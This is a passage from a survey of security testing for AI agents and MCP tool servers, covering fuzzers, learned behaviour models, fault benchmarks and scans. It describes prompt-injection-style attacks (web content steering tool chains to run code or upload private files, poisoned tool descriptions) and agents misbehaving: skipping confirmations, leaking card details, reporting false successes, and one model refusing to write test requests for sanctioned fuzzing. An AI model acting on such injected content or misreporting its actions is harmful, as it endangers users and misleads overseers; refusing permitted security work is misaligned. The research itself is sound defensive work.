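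VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE identifiers when the paper appeared in May 2026. In this scan, Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the agent's call produced an observable effect, which is strong evidence for each flaw. The total, about one flaw per 376 repositories, is weak evidence of how common flaws are, because VIPER-MCP covers only three types of flaw and its agent cannot test a server that depends on an unavailable outside service. Sun and colleagues also excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands.

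An accuracy test compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | Benign servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 (92%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 (36%) | 56 (43%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 35 (27%) | 32 (25%) |

The test favours VIPER-MCP, because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to types of flaw that it does not look for, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers. It missed 16% of those, about twice its overall miss rate of 7.7%. The test also let VIPER-MCP count a flaw as soon as the argument reached the risky operation, even without a visible effect.

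In this comparison, MCPSafetyScanner comes closest to testing by conversation alone. Its agents probe a running server without guidance from the code, and they flagged a larger share of the benign servers than of the vulnerable ones. Sun and colleagues explain that it often treats a powerful tool as a compromised one. They also changed its reporting instructions to get a yes-or-no verdict, and some of the alarms on benign servers may concern problems outside the three types.

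Another experiment separated the model that writes the test requests from the model that acts as the agent. The researchers tried every pairing of five models on the 130 vulnerable servers. The table shows, for three of the test-writing models, how many servers had at least one flaw triggered.

| Test writer | GLM-4-32B as agent | Llama-3.3-70B as agent | Qwen3-235B as agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 as agent | GPT-5.4-mini as agent |
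|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77 | 80 | 75 | 72 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost useless as a test writer because it refused to write the attack requests. But as the agent, it protected the servers hardly better than the other models did, so a model that refuses to write attacks may not stop them when it uses a tool. VIPER-MCP's monitor showed how far each argument had got inside the server, an advantage most attackers lack. None of the five models was among the strongest of its time, so the numbers may differ for current agents.

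### Flaws that span several tools

Some risks appear only when an agent combines tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix a bug. It searches the web for a patch, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger who controls the web page choose what code runs on the user's machine.

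The 20 agent applications in the study have 998 tools, or about 50 each, which is too many to try every sequence. ChainFuzzer narrows the search by working backwards from tools whose input can influence a risky operation in their code. It found 199 such tools by analysing each tool's code, then looked for tools that could supply their input.

Two tools can connect directly, as when a search tool returns a web address that a download tool takes as input, or through something stored, as when one tool writes a file that another reads. These rules allow many sequences that no realistic task would need, so a language model filtered those out, leaving 2,388. In a manual check of 200, every link was correct in 183 (91.5%).

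The agent has to follow the planned sequence, and a deviation at any step can make the run fail. In a test on the same 200 sequences, ChainFuzzer's first requests succeeded in 27% of runs. ChainFuzzer compares the agent's actual calls with the planned ones and repairs the request where they differ, for instance by adding a step that creates a missing file. After these repairs, 95% of runs succeeded. A request moves to the next stage after five successful runs in a row, and 2,213 requests met this requirement.

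ChainFuzzer then puts a test value at the start of the sequence and checks what happens at the end. It reported 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of the flaws (82.74%) needed more than one tool. The test value came from the user's request in 225 cases and from outside content, such as a web page or a stored file, in the other 140. In those 140 cases, an attacker would not have to talk to the agent.

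The 83% depends heavily on what counts as a separate flaw. Only 199 tools have a risky operation, so some of the 365 flaws must end in the same tool, and Wu and colleagues do not explain how they decided that two flaws were distinct. ChainFuzzer reported 63 flaws that involved only one tool, whereas the AgentFuzz study, which included 13 of the same 20 applications, found 34 flaws in all, though the versions and models differ.

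ChainFuzzer's test oracles may also explain part of the gap. For system commands, they require only that the test value influence a command the tool runs. A tool meant to run commands meets this condition by design, and VIPER-MCP would exclude such a tool. Some of the 302 flaws may therefore come from the agent's freedom to combine tools rather than from a coding mistake in any of them. These flaws can be just as dangerous, but they need a different remedy. Wu and colleagues recommend that agent software record where each value came from, so that it can prevent web page text from becoming a command.

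Their data also show that a few clean runs are weak evidence that an agent is safe. For each of 100 flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, they repeated the original test value five times. That value triggered the flaw in 18% of the runs, whereas varied test values did so in 89%. If every flaw had an 18% chance of appearing in each run, five independent runs would all miss it 37% of the time (0.82⁵).

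### Requirements, costs and false alarms

| Fuzzer | What it needs | Test oracle | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | Tool documentation and a tool it can run | Tool error, or inconsistent and implausible answers | None for errors, 46% of reported wrong answers | 5,818 test requests |
| AgentFuzz | The agent's source code and a running copy | Test value reaches a risky operation | None in 34 reports | 3.5 CPU hours and 0.69 million tokens per agent |
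| VIPER-MCP | The server's source code and a running copy | Test value reaches a risky operation, plus a visible effect in the large scan | None on 130 benign servers | 15 minutes per server |
| ChainFuzzer | The tools' source code and a running agent | A separate check for each type of flaw | Not reported | 3.4 hours and 6 million tokens per application |

All four need more than a conversation to work from. ToolFuzz needs the least extra information, because its search for wrong answers requires only the documentation and a record of the tool calls.

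The false-alarm figures measure different things. ToolFuzz's 46% is the share of its reports that were false alarms, while VIPER-MCP's 0% is the share of benign test servers that it wrongly flagged. If only one server in a thousand were vulnerable, a scanner that flagged 1% of benign servers would still produce about ten false alarms for every vulnerable server.

Testing through an agent is also slow. ChainFuzzer made 236,000 tool calls in 68 hours, or about one per second, whereas ToFu, which calls tools directly, made a median of about 43 per second. Grammar mining through an agent would be slow for the same reason. A worse problem is that a membership query has to deliver one exact string, and the model may send a different one.

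### Coverage of the argument space

A systematic test would measure how much of the range of possible arguments it had tried, as k-path coverage does for the combinations in a grammar. None of these four fuzzers measures this. ChainFuzzer is fairly systematic about sequences of tools, but it considers only sequences that end in an operation on its list. AgentFuzz works through the listed operations one by one and stops testing each as soon as one request succeeds. Its solver handles only the conditions in the code on the way to the operation. VIPER-MCP also looks for an argument that reaches a chosen target and does not map what else the tool accepts.

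If the calendar tool `add_event` only adds a record and uses none of the listed operations, AgentFuzz, VIPER-MCP and ChainFuzzer would not target it. They would not discover that it accepts a priority of 6 or an event that ends before it starts. ToolFuzz generates a wider range of arguments, but it would detect these faults only if they caused an error or an inconsistent answer.

ToolFuzz comes close to combining the two kinds of testing, because it fuzzes the tool directly and then checks whether an ordinary request can lead an agent to the same failure. A grammar-based fuzzer could supply the arguments for the direct stage and record which parts of the format it covered, but none of the four studies tried this.

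## Learning a model of an agent's behaviour from outside

Testers of ordinary software often learn a model of a program while they test it. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) reviews 52 papers on this approach. Most use an algorithm such as L* to build a finite-state model from the program's outputs, then look for inputs on which the model and the program differ. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) mentions successful uses on network protocols such as TCP and SSH. The standard algorithms assume that a program always gives the same output for the same input. An agent may break this assumption because its language model can respond to the same request with different tool calls.

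The grammar of the calendar tool `add_event` defines which arguments the tool accepts, while a model of an agent describes what the agent does. A distribution over calls might show that an agent asked for a top-priority passport reminder sends priority 1 in 90% of runs, sends priority 5 in 9% and asks a question in the other 1%. A model of action sequences covers a whole session, in which the agent might look up a date, ask for confirmation and then add the event. An accurate grammar would not reveal that the agent sometimes sends priority 5, which the tool accepts, or that it adds events before the user has confirmed them.

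Measuring the distribution also takes many runs. If the agent makes a particular call in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### When the same string gets different answers

Unreliable answers are a serious problem for grammar miners such as Arvada, which cancel a merge if the parser rejects any of up to 50 sample strings. Suppose a tester mines a tool's grammar through an agent, and each valid string is accepted only 95% of the time because the agent sometimes rewords it or refuses. The probability that 50 independent strings are all accepted is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. The miner would discard about 92% of the correct merges it tested with 50 strings, and its grammar would probably generate little beyond the seeds.

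The usual remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. With five repeats, a valid string fails only if the agent blocks it at least three times, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The whole check then succeeds about 94% of the time but takes 250 queries instead of 50.

Ferreira and colleagues tried to reduce the number of queries a learner has to repeat when answers conflict. An ordinary learner builds its model directly from the answers, so a conflict forces it to start again and repeat its queries. Their framework stores the answers separately. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the framework updates the store and restarts the learner, which can reread the stored answers without querying the system again. The researchers simulated noise on models of 36 real systems with 4 to 66 states. Their framework learned the correct model in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5%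 for the standard method.

It is unclear how much noise the framework withstood, because the description of the experiment gives the chance of an error in each symbol as 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, but the graphs give the same numbers as percentages. For a query of 20 symbols at the highest noise level, the chance of at least one error is 88% if the description is correct and 2% if the graphs are.

Repetition does not help when the error is always the same, as when an agent always changes priority 6 to 5. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) examines errors that never change. L* worked well with random errors but poorly with errors that followed a pattern.

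*Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) presents CAPAL, an algorithm that assumes some answers to membership queries are permanently wrong but every counterexample is correct. The paper proves that CAPAL converges if it has a perfect way to check whether its automaton matches the target, which a tester of a black-box program does not have.

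The same researchers used CAPAL in *CEDAR* (2026), a system that controls a player in Minecraft. A language model judges whether a sequence of events satisfies an instruction such as sleeping at night, and CAPAL learns an automaton from its answers. Running the automaton in the game reveals some of the language model's mistakes, and for instructions like this one a person may also supply corrections. In all five trials, the player found a diamond and obeyed the sleeping rule. Four versions of two agents that write code never did both in the same trial, but five trials are too few to estimate success rates.

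In CEDAR, the language model is the teacher, and its wrong answers are errors to remove. A tester studying an agent, however, also wants to learn how its behaviour varies. An agent that sends the wrong priority in 9% of runs has a fault, which a majority vote would usually hide. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019) presents a version of L\* that keeps such variation by sampling the system repeatedly and learning how likely each output is after each input. To use it on an agent, a tester would first have to reduce free-form requests and replies to a fixed list of inputs and outputs.

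Another option is to learn from existing records without querying the agent. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) argues that testers cannot query an agent thousands of times while it operates live software. Its method needs only 2 to 10 recorded runs. It identifies the states that every successful run must pass through and treats others, such as loading screens, as optional. With so few runs, an optional step can look essential by chance. A step that occurs in half of all runs has a 25% chance of appearing in both of two recorded runs, but only a 0.1% chance of appearing in all of ten.

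### A graph mined from conversations

In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn a model of an agent's action sequences through its chat interface. Their tool, AgentEval, can only start a new session, send a message and read the reply. It tests what they call workflow boundaries, the points at which an agent should check something before it continues, for example by asking the customer to confirm a cancellation.

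AgentEval starts with 12 conversations of up to six turns each. It uses the first to ask what the agent can do, the next two to carry out ordinary tasks, and the fourth to repeat an earlier request and check whether the agent handles it consistently. For the other eight, a language model chooses behaviour to explore that earlier conversations have not covered well.

A language model then labels each of the agent's replies with the step it represents, giving the same label to differently worded requests for a booking number. Each label becomes a node in a graph. If one step directly follows another in any conversation, AgentEval draws an arrow between them and records what the user did in between. For an invented calendar agent, part of the graph might be:

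```
ask_for_details -- user gives title and date --> ask_to_confirm
ask_to_confirm  -- user agrees ---------------> report_event_added
ask_to_confirm  -- user changes the date -----> ask_to_confirm
```

AgentEval goes through the nodes a few at a time and has the language model write tests that disturb the conversation near each one. In a test of `ask_to_confirm`, for example, the user might withdraw the request at that point. If the disturbance needs earlier turns, the test first repeats the steps that lead there. The language model then judges the result in a separate call, using only the conversation.

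Lin and colleagues briefly note that classical automata learning depends on membership and equivalence queries "that a conversational target does not answer". Their own method shows part of the difficulty, because the agent replies in ordinary text that a language model has to interpret. No reply can establish that a sequence of steps is impossible, so a missing arrow in the resulting graph means only that AgentEval did not observe that transition. Lin and colleagues also note that the graph can contain paths that no single conversation followed, because it joins pieces of different conversations.

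Four customer-service agents each went through five rounds of up to 50 boundary tests. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking at the customer's request without first asking for confirmation. A banking agent read out a customer's stored card details after the caller gave the wrong ones.

Another language model, which had access to the agents' code and tool calls, attributed 81 failed boundary tests to real faults. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed only 43. By a rough estimate from the published averages, the judge reported about 120 failures, so a little over a third were real.

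Lin and colleagues also compared AgentEval with simpler ways of writing boundary tests from the same kind of conversations. The last column is the sum of the four agents' averages.

| How the tests were written | Distinct boundaries per agent | Confirmed failures per round |
|---|---|---|
| From the conversations alone | 36.2 to 39.0 | 6.4 |
| By disturbing a random turn | 28.0 to 36.2 | 7.8 |
| With a summary of the graph | 35.6 to 41.0 | 4.2 |
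| For each node of the graph (AgentEval) | 38.8 to 46.0 | 8.6 |

Working through the graph's nodes spread the tests over more boundaries, but disturbing turns chosen at random revealed nearly as many failures. The numbers are too small to establish that the graph helps find more faults.

The researchers also tested AgentEval on planted faults. On average, it detected 28 of 32 faulty rules in the agents' instructions but only 17 of 29 faults in their tools. In the retail tests, the agent often worked out the correct value from the context when a tool returned a wrong one, so the conversation looked normal. A tool that silently changed the amount of a refund would also go undetected if the agent reported the expected amount.

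### Probabilities from recorded runs

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns a probabilistic model of action sequences from logs of the agent's actions and the responses to them. A tester who sees only the chat therefore cannot apply this method.

A language model first reads the logs and proposes categories for the actions and responses. It merges categories that mean nearly the same thing, then labels every step with one action category and one response category. For a calendar agent, a step might become "search calendar, event found". An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the simplified records in a tree, where records that begin the same way share a branch. It merges points in the tree whose continuations look statistically similar and calculates the probability of each next step from how often it occurs in the records. The result is a Markov chain, a model in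 which the probability of the next step depends only on the current state.

Much like L*, Alergia distinguishes states by comparing what can follow them. Two steps with the same label can be separate states if the agent tends to act differently after them. This lets the chain capture some of the agent's history, which a simple count of which label follows which would lose.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied ATLAS to a security-testing agent, with 20 runs on each of 12 practice machines. In one of the models, once the agent had found the information it needed, it finished the task immediately in 30% of cases and explored further first in the other 70%. A single log would not show this pattern, and the chain does not explain it. The 30% figure is also imprecise. If all 20 runs reached that point once, 30% would be six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 52%.

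Some evidence suggests that the chains contain useful information. When the researchers used them to suggest one step at a time to two smaller models working on the same machines, one model's successes rose from 1 to 23 in 60 runs, and the other's from 3 to 17. These results do not measure how accurately a chain predicts new runs by the original agent, which a tester would need to know before treating unusual behaviour as a fault.

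The simplification also removes details that matter for fuzzing. If ATLAS put every call to `add_event` in the category "create event", calls with priorities 1 and 5 would look the same in the model. More detailed categories would keep the difference but leave fewer examples of each step, so the probabilities would be less reliable.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues simplified the chains again to make them readable. They cut one chain from 57 states to 7 by removing loops and any state that did not lead to success. They cut another from 41 states to 7 by keeping only the most probable transitions and merging groups of states that lead back to one another. They acknowledge that an important step can disappear into a merged group, as one did here. Removing improbable transitions is also risky for a security tester, because a dangerous action may be rare. The researchers have not yet tried ATLAS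 on other kinds of agent and expect that long or varied tasks may be hard to model.

### When a failed test is valid evidence

Variation between runs also affects what a tester can conclude from a failure. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies fault injection, in which a tester makes a tool return false information and observes how the agent responds. In one test, an airline tool reports that it has changed a booking but leaves it unchanged. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again. If it tells the customer that the change succeeded, it has either ignored contrary evidence or never looked for any, and these are different faults.

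To separate them, He and colleagues record when the contrary evidence appears and when the agent first uses the affected information. They include a fault only if they can show that the agent could have obtained the evidence in time through its normal tools. The evidence must also contradict the false statement itself. For example, a list of product options does not show that an order contains the wrong option until the agent can tell which option the customer ordered.

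The study covers 1,191 runs with four types of fault and five language models. For the false booking change, the published counts for the first run of each case give this breakdown:

| Agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Agent relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

The agents relied on the false report, spreading the error, in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In only 17 of those, counted in the first row, had the agent already seen evidence against the report. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the report every time and never reread the booking first, so its 100% failure rate doesn't measure how it handles contrary evidence. The breakdown does not prove that seeing the evidence earlier would have prevented the other failures, because the models that check more often may also be more careful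 in other ways.

When He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to reread the booking, the number of runs in which agents saw the evidence in time fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and the number in which they relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

Repeating a test in SSCBench did not always reproduce the same conditions. Three of the models were run up to three times on each case. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the same model on the same case received the evidence at different stages, for example before using the information in one run and after using it in another. ToFu's results also varied between runs, but ToFu had stored the language model's answers, whereas in SSCBench the model chooses again what to look at in each run. A single SSCBench run therefore cannot show how an agent usually responds to a fault.

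Automated analysis of the records was only partly successful. He and colleagues compared several methods with human judgements of 120 runs. The two best methods on the full set, both based on language models, had an F1 of 0.82 for detecting that an agent had relied on false information, but they identified the exact step where it first did so in only about half of the cases. They also often reported reliance when there was none, in 16 of the 20 such runs that one method classified and 16 of the 30 that the other did.

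## Surveys of faults in deployed tool servers

Each fuzzer described so far looks for particular kinds of flaw, so its results do not show what share of all faults this kind of testing could find. To estimate that share, researchers have to collect faults from many servers and sort them afterwards. They have collected them from bug reports, source code and scans of public servers.

### Two collections of bug reports

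*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, March 2026) classifies faults reported on GitHub. The researchers found 13,555 projects that use the official Python software development kit. After they excluded unpopular projects, tutorials and projects that use MCP only for testing, 279 remained, with 8,304 closed issues (public reports, requests or questions) in English. GPT-4o-mini picked out the bug reports and removed duplicates, abandoned reports and bugs that nobody could reproduce, which left 3,282. In a trial on 40 issues, the model agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, so it probably discarded some real bugs.

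Most of these bugs had little to do with MCP. To find those that did, the researchers grouped the reports by topic with a clustering program, kept the groups about MCP, and added any other report whose summary mentioned it. Two of them independently read the resulting 407 reports and described each fault in their own words. They met after each batch of about 25 to merge their descriptions into categories. They set aside 24 reports with unclear causes and gave the other 383 a total of 419 labels, because some described several faults.

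Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues published the other classification, *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, in June 2026. They started from two public directories and covered servers in any programming language. They kept 473 active projects, selected the 200 with the most bug-related discussions, and searched those discussions for 31 terms related to MCP. Two researchers read the 2,016 matches and confirmed 833 faults that occur while a server is running. They left out 489 discussions about build or environment errors. They disagreed on 52 of the 833 faults when sorting them into the final categories.

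Owotogbe and colleagues chose the projects with the most reported bugs, which gave them a wide variety of faults but not a representative sample. They warn that their counts do not estimate how common each fault is among MCP servers in general.

### Faults in arguments and replies

In the March study, faults in calling tools or handling their replies account for 81 of the 419 labels:

| Where the fault lies | Labels | Share |
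|---|---|---|
| Connection between the server and the agent software | 120 | 29% |
| Server setup and environment | 115 | 27% |
| Tool calls | 63 | 15% |
| Tool registration, permissions, dependencies and connections | 52 | 12% |
| Documentation | 29 | 7% |
| General programming | 22 | 5% |
| Tool responses | 18 | 4% |

Only 21 of the labels for tool calls clearly concern structured arguments. Of these, 14 are mismatches between a tool's declared parameters and the input it receives, and seven are faults in parsing arguments or in outdated interfaces. At most 13 more involve text with its own format: five for file paths, three for database queries or transactions, three for web addresses and two for other queries. A mined grammar would probably help most with these 13. Seven tool responses had the wrong format and another seven were too large.

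A single ordinary call can reveal some input faults without a fuzzer. For example, in one project the tools expected their arguments in a wrapper object that clients could not handle, so calls failed with a type error.

The two largest of the June study's 11 fault categories are tool faults (192 cases, 23%) and data and schema faults (147 cases, 18%). Both cover more than input handling, since the tool category includes tools missing from the server's list and the data category includes replies that lack a required field. An input fuzzer could detect a faulty reply if its test oracle compared replies with the declared output schema.

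The data category also includes values that satisfy the schema but break the program's assumptions. Owotogbe and colleagues give an example from Apache APISIX, a gateway for web traffic. A language model service returned null, JSON's marker for an absent value, in the reply's content field. The interface allowed null, but later code assumed the field contained text and failed.

The same mistake can occur with arguments. If the calendar tool's schema allowed a null location but its code tried to measure the location's length, a call with null would pass the schema check and then crash the tool. A fuzzer working from the schema could easily test null.

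Other faults produce no error. In a note-taking server called Basic Memory, a lookup function found notes when the address contained hyphens but returned an empty result when it contained underscores, even though matching notes existed. Comparing the results for the two spellings would reveal this fault, which a test oracle that checks only for crashes would miss.

### A scan of public servers

*Exposed by Design* reports tests of live servers in July 2026. Its author, Nicolás Padilla, gathered possible addresses from 11 sources, including software directories, public records of website certificates and internet-wide scanning services. He sent each address an MCP opening message, and 640 servers replied correctly over four rounds. He ran the full set of tests on 414 of them. The others rejected the test messages, sent replies that did not follow JSON-RPC, or went offline before he could run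 the full set.

Five of the weaknesses that the scanner looked for concern input:

| Weakness | Servers | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 | 13% |
| Command injection | 38 | 9% |
| Fails to enforce the declared schema | 31 | 7% |
| Contacts internal addresses chosen by the caller | 29 | 7% |
| Mishandles manipulated resource addresses | 24 | 6% |

A server can appear in more than one row, so the share with at least one of these weaknesses is between 13% and 42%. The most common weakness, accepting malformed messages, may also be the least harmful because, as in the probe of 32 public servers, it does not by itself cause damage.

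The scanner often relied on indirect signs, such as a longer reply or a delay, and Padilla describes the counts as estimates. He checked the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 flaws to developers. One was in a document server that would fetch any web address. When he gave it the internal address of a cloud provider's credential service, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The server probably tried to contact the address, but the delay could also mean that the connection timed out. Padilla did not retrieve the contents. Doing so would have settled the question but might have exposed real credentials.

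Other ethical limits narrowed the tests. Padilla did not try to overload any server, so he could have missed faults like the hangs and resource exhaustion that Arefin and colleagues found in Python Liquid. He used no login details and opened at most three connections at a time to each address on shared hosting platforms. Grammar mining can take thousands of queries, so it would be hard to justify under such rules. It might also be impossible to finish, because 193 (42%) of the 464 servers that replied on 21 July no longer did so three days later.

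### Reading the code of 10,121 servers

A survey of source code can include servers that are offline or run only on users' own machines. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) collected code from GitHub and four MCP directories between April and July 2025. Removing duplicates and projects without tools left 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

Their program, SCAN-MCP, locates the code behind each tool. A language model then suggests ways in which untrusted input could reach a risky operation, either within one tool or through several. Fixed rules discard implausible suggestions, and the model describes a test for each of the rest. This produced 27,123 reports:

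| Type of flaw | Reports involving one tool | Reports involving several tools |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, including command execution | 6,384 | 2,285 |
| Access control, including overly broad file access | 4,933 | 4,178 |
| Contacting internal addresses | 2,836 | 231 |
| Insecure design | 2,547 | 1,070 |
| Other | 2,001 | 658 |

Analysts installed a sample of 100 servers on isolated machines and tested all 150 reports about them. They confirmed 124, or 83%. Some of the other 26 may also be real, because missing login details or outside services blocked some of the tests. When the researchers removed the filters that discard weakly supported suggestions, the analysts confirmed 168 flaws in the same servers, including all 124 from before, so the standard version had missed at least 44.

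The 83% may not apply to the full collection. The sample averaged 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 overall. Servers with 50 or more tools account for 31% of the reports involving several tools in the full collection, but none of those in the sample.

The 9,220 reports of injection or of contact with internal addresses through a single tool, 34% of the total, are the best match for argument fuzzing. Some of these faults do not require unusual input. In one published case, a tool runs any system command it receives, so an ordinary command is enough to expose the fault.

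*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) applied code analysers to 222 popular Python servers. SQL injection made up 6.7% of the 15,962 findings, but the researchers did not run the servers to confirm the findings. The comparison by Zha and colleagues suggests caution about such counts, because they tested 141 reports from Semgrep, a different code analyser, and confirmed only 27.

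### Faults that varied arguments would not reveal

Missing authentication is the most common weakness in *Exposed by Design*. Of the 414 servers tested, 380 (92%) did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access to an account. Some of the 380 had other protection, such as a secret key. In the round on 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credentials. The 92% is also partly due to how Padilla selected servers, since he did not test those that rejected his messages.

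In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, missing or faulty authentication and authorization account for 53% of the findings. A tester can detect missing authentication by sending one valid request without credentials, and trying more arguments doesn't help detect it.

Misleading tool descriptions need a different kind of test, because the fault lies in text that the model reads before it writes a call. Padilla's scanner flagged 47 servers (11%) for signs of tool poisoning, such as tool definitions that change during a session or hidden instructions in a description. To find such faults, a tester has to examine the descriptions, compare them over time, or observe how they affect an agent.

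Setup and connection problems account for 235 of the 419 labels (56%) in the March collection of bug reports. In one case, the Claude desktop app could not start a server because it did not search the folder that contained the program. In another, a server printed ordinary status messages into the channel reserved for JSON-RPC, which made it unusable. A fuzzer that starts from a working installation would miss the first problem, but would trigger the second with any call that printed a message, whatever the call's arguments.

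A few of those 235 labels do concern arguments, but the language model caused those faults. In a home automation system, a model used a device's identifier successfully once and then "corrected" it, so its later calls referred to a device that did not exist. Fuzzing the server directly would not reveal this fault, but testing through the agent might.

Some flaws appear only after a sequence of calls. In the sample of 100 servers, analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 reports that involved several tools. None of the 19 flaws appeared when the analysts repeated each test with only the last call, keeping the same starting state and permissions and trying several forms of input. All 19 came from nine servers, so the result may depend on a few similar designs.

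One such flaw was in a browser tool server. An agent could open an attacker's page, click the upload button and send the page a private file from the user's computer. Each action is normal for a browser. The developers first said the problem was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later they changed how the server handles upload paths. A fuzzer that passes results from one tool to another, as RESTler does for web services, might find some flaws of this kind. It would also need a test oracle that recognizes the file as private.

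### The share within reach of input fuzzing

These studies allow rough estimates of how many faults a tester could reveal by varying the arguments of single calls. The narrow estimates in this table count only the categories closest to input handling, while the broad ones include whole categories that also contain other faults.

| Study | What it counts | Narrow estimate | Broad estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
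| Taraghi and colleagues | 419 fault labels | 5% (argument types and parsing) | 19% (all tool calls and responses) |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | 833 faults | | 41% (all tool, data and schema faults) |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 servers | 13% (the most common input weakness) | 42% (all five, if no server had more than one) |
| Zha and colleagues | 27,123 mostly unconfirmed reports | 34% (injection and internal addresses, one tool) | 52% (the same plus access control, one tool) |

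Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they count different things. The figures also depend on each survey's scope. If Owotogbe and colleagues had included the 489 build and environment errors, their 41% would have been 26%, closer to the 19% from the other collection of bug reports.

Input handling makes up a larger share of the suspected security flaws than of the ordinary bugs, at least partly because of how researchers found the flaws. SCAN-MCP searches for untrusted input that reaches a risky operation, so many of its reports concern input. Bug reports come from people trying to get software to work, who are unlikely to overlook a server that will not start.

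Issue trackers contain only what someone noticed and chose to report. If the calendar tool accepted a priority of 6, most users would never find out. Surveys of developers suggest that trackers miss some common faults. In the March study, only 4% of the labels were for faults in tool responses, but 67% of the 41 people who answered its survey had encountered such faults, more than had encountered any other type. This evidence is weak because few people answered, although the researchers had found more than 10,000 addresses for invitations, and those who had experienced problems may have been more likely to answer. Developers may also handle security flaws privately, without a public report.

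The March study may also understate input faults because Taraghi and colleagues set aside bugs that were not specific to MCP, including 142 in handling file paths and web addresses and 66 in handling data types and schemas. Some of these were probably in code that a tool call could reach.

Internet scans have different gaps. Padilla's 640 servers are a small part of the more than 21,000 that the scanning company Censys counted in May 2026. His method could not include servers that run on a user's own computer or test tools that require a login, so it overrepresents open servers and misses any input flaws that only authorized users can trigger.

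Collections of open-source code include local servers but omit companies' private tools. Private tools may have more undocumented formats, such as internal customer numbers or search languages, which would make a mined grammar more useful, but none of these studies can show this. The code and bug reports also predate the July 2026 version of MCP, which allowed developers to put more of a tool's rules in its schema. Zha and colleagues finished collecting in July 2025, and Owotogbe and colleagues in September 2025.

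A fuzzer may also miss a fault that it could reach. In many of the servers that other analysers had flagged, for example, ToFu never reached the code that does the tools' work.
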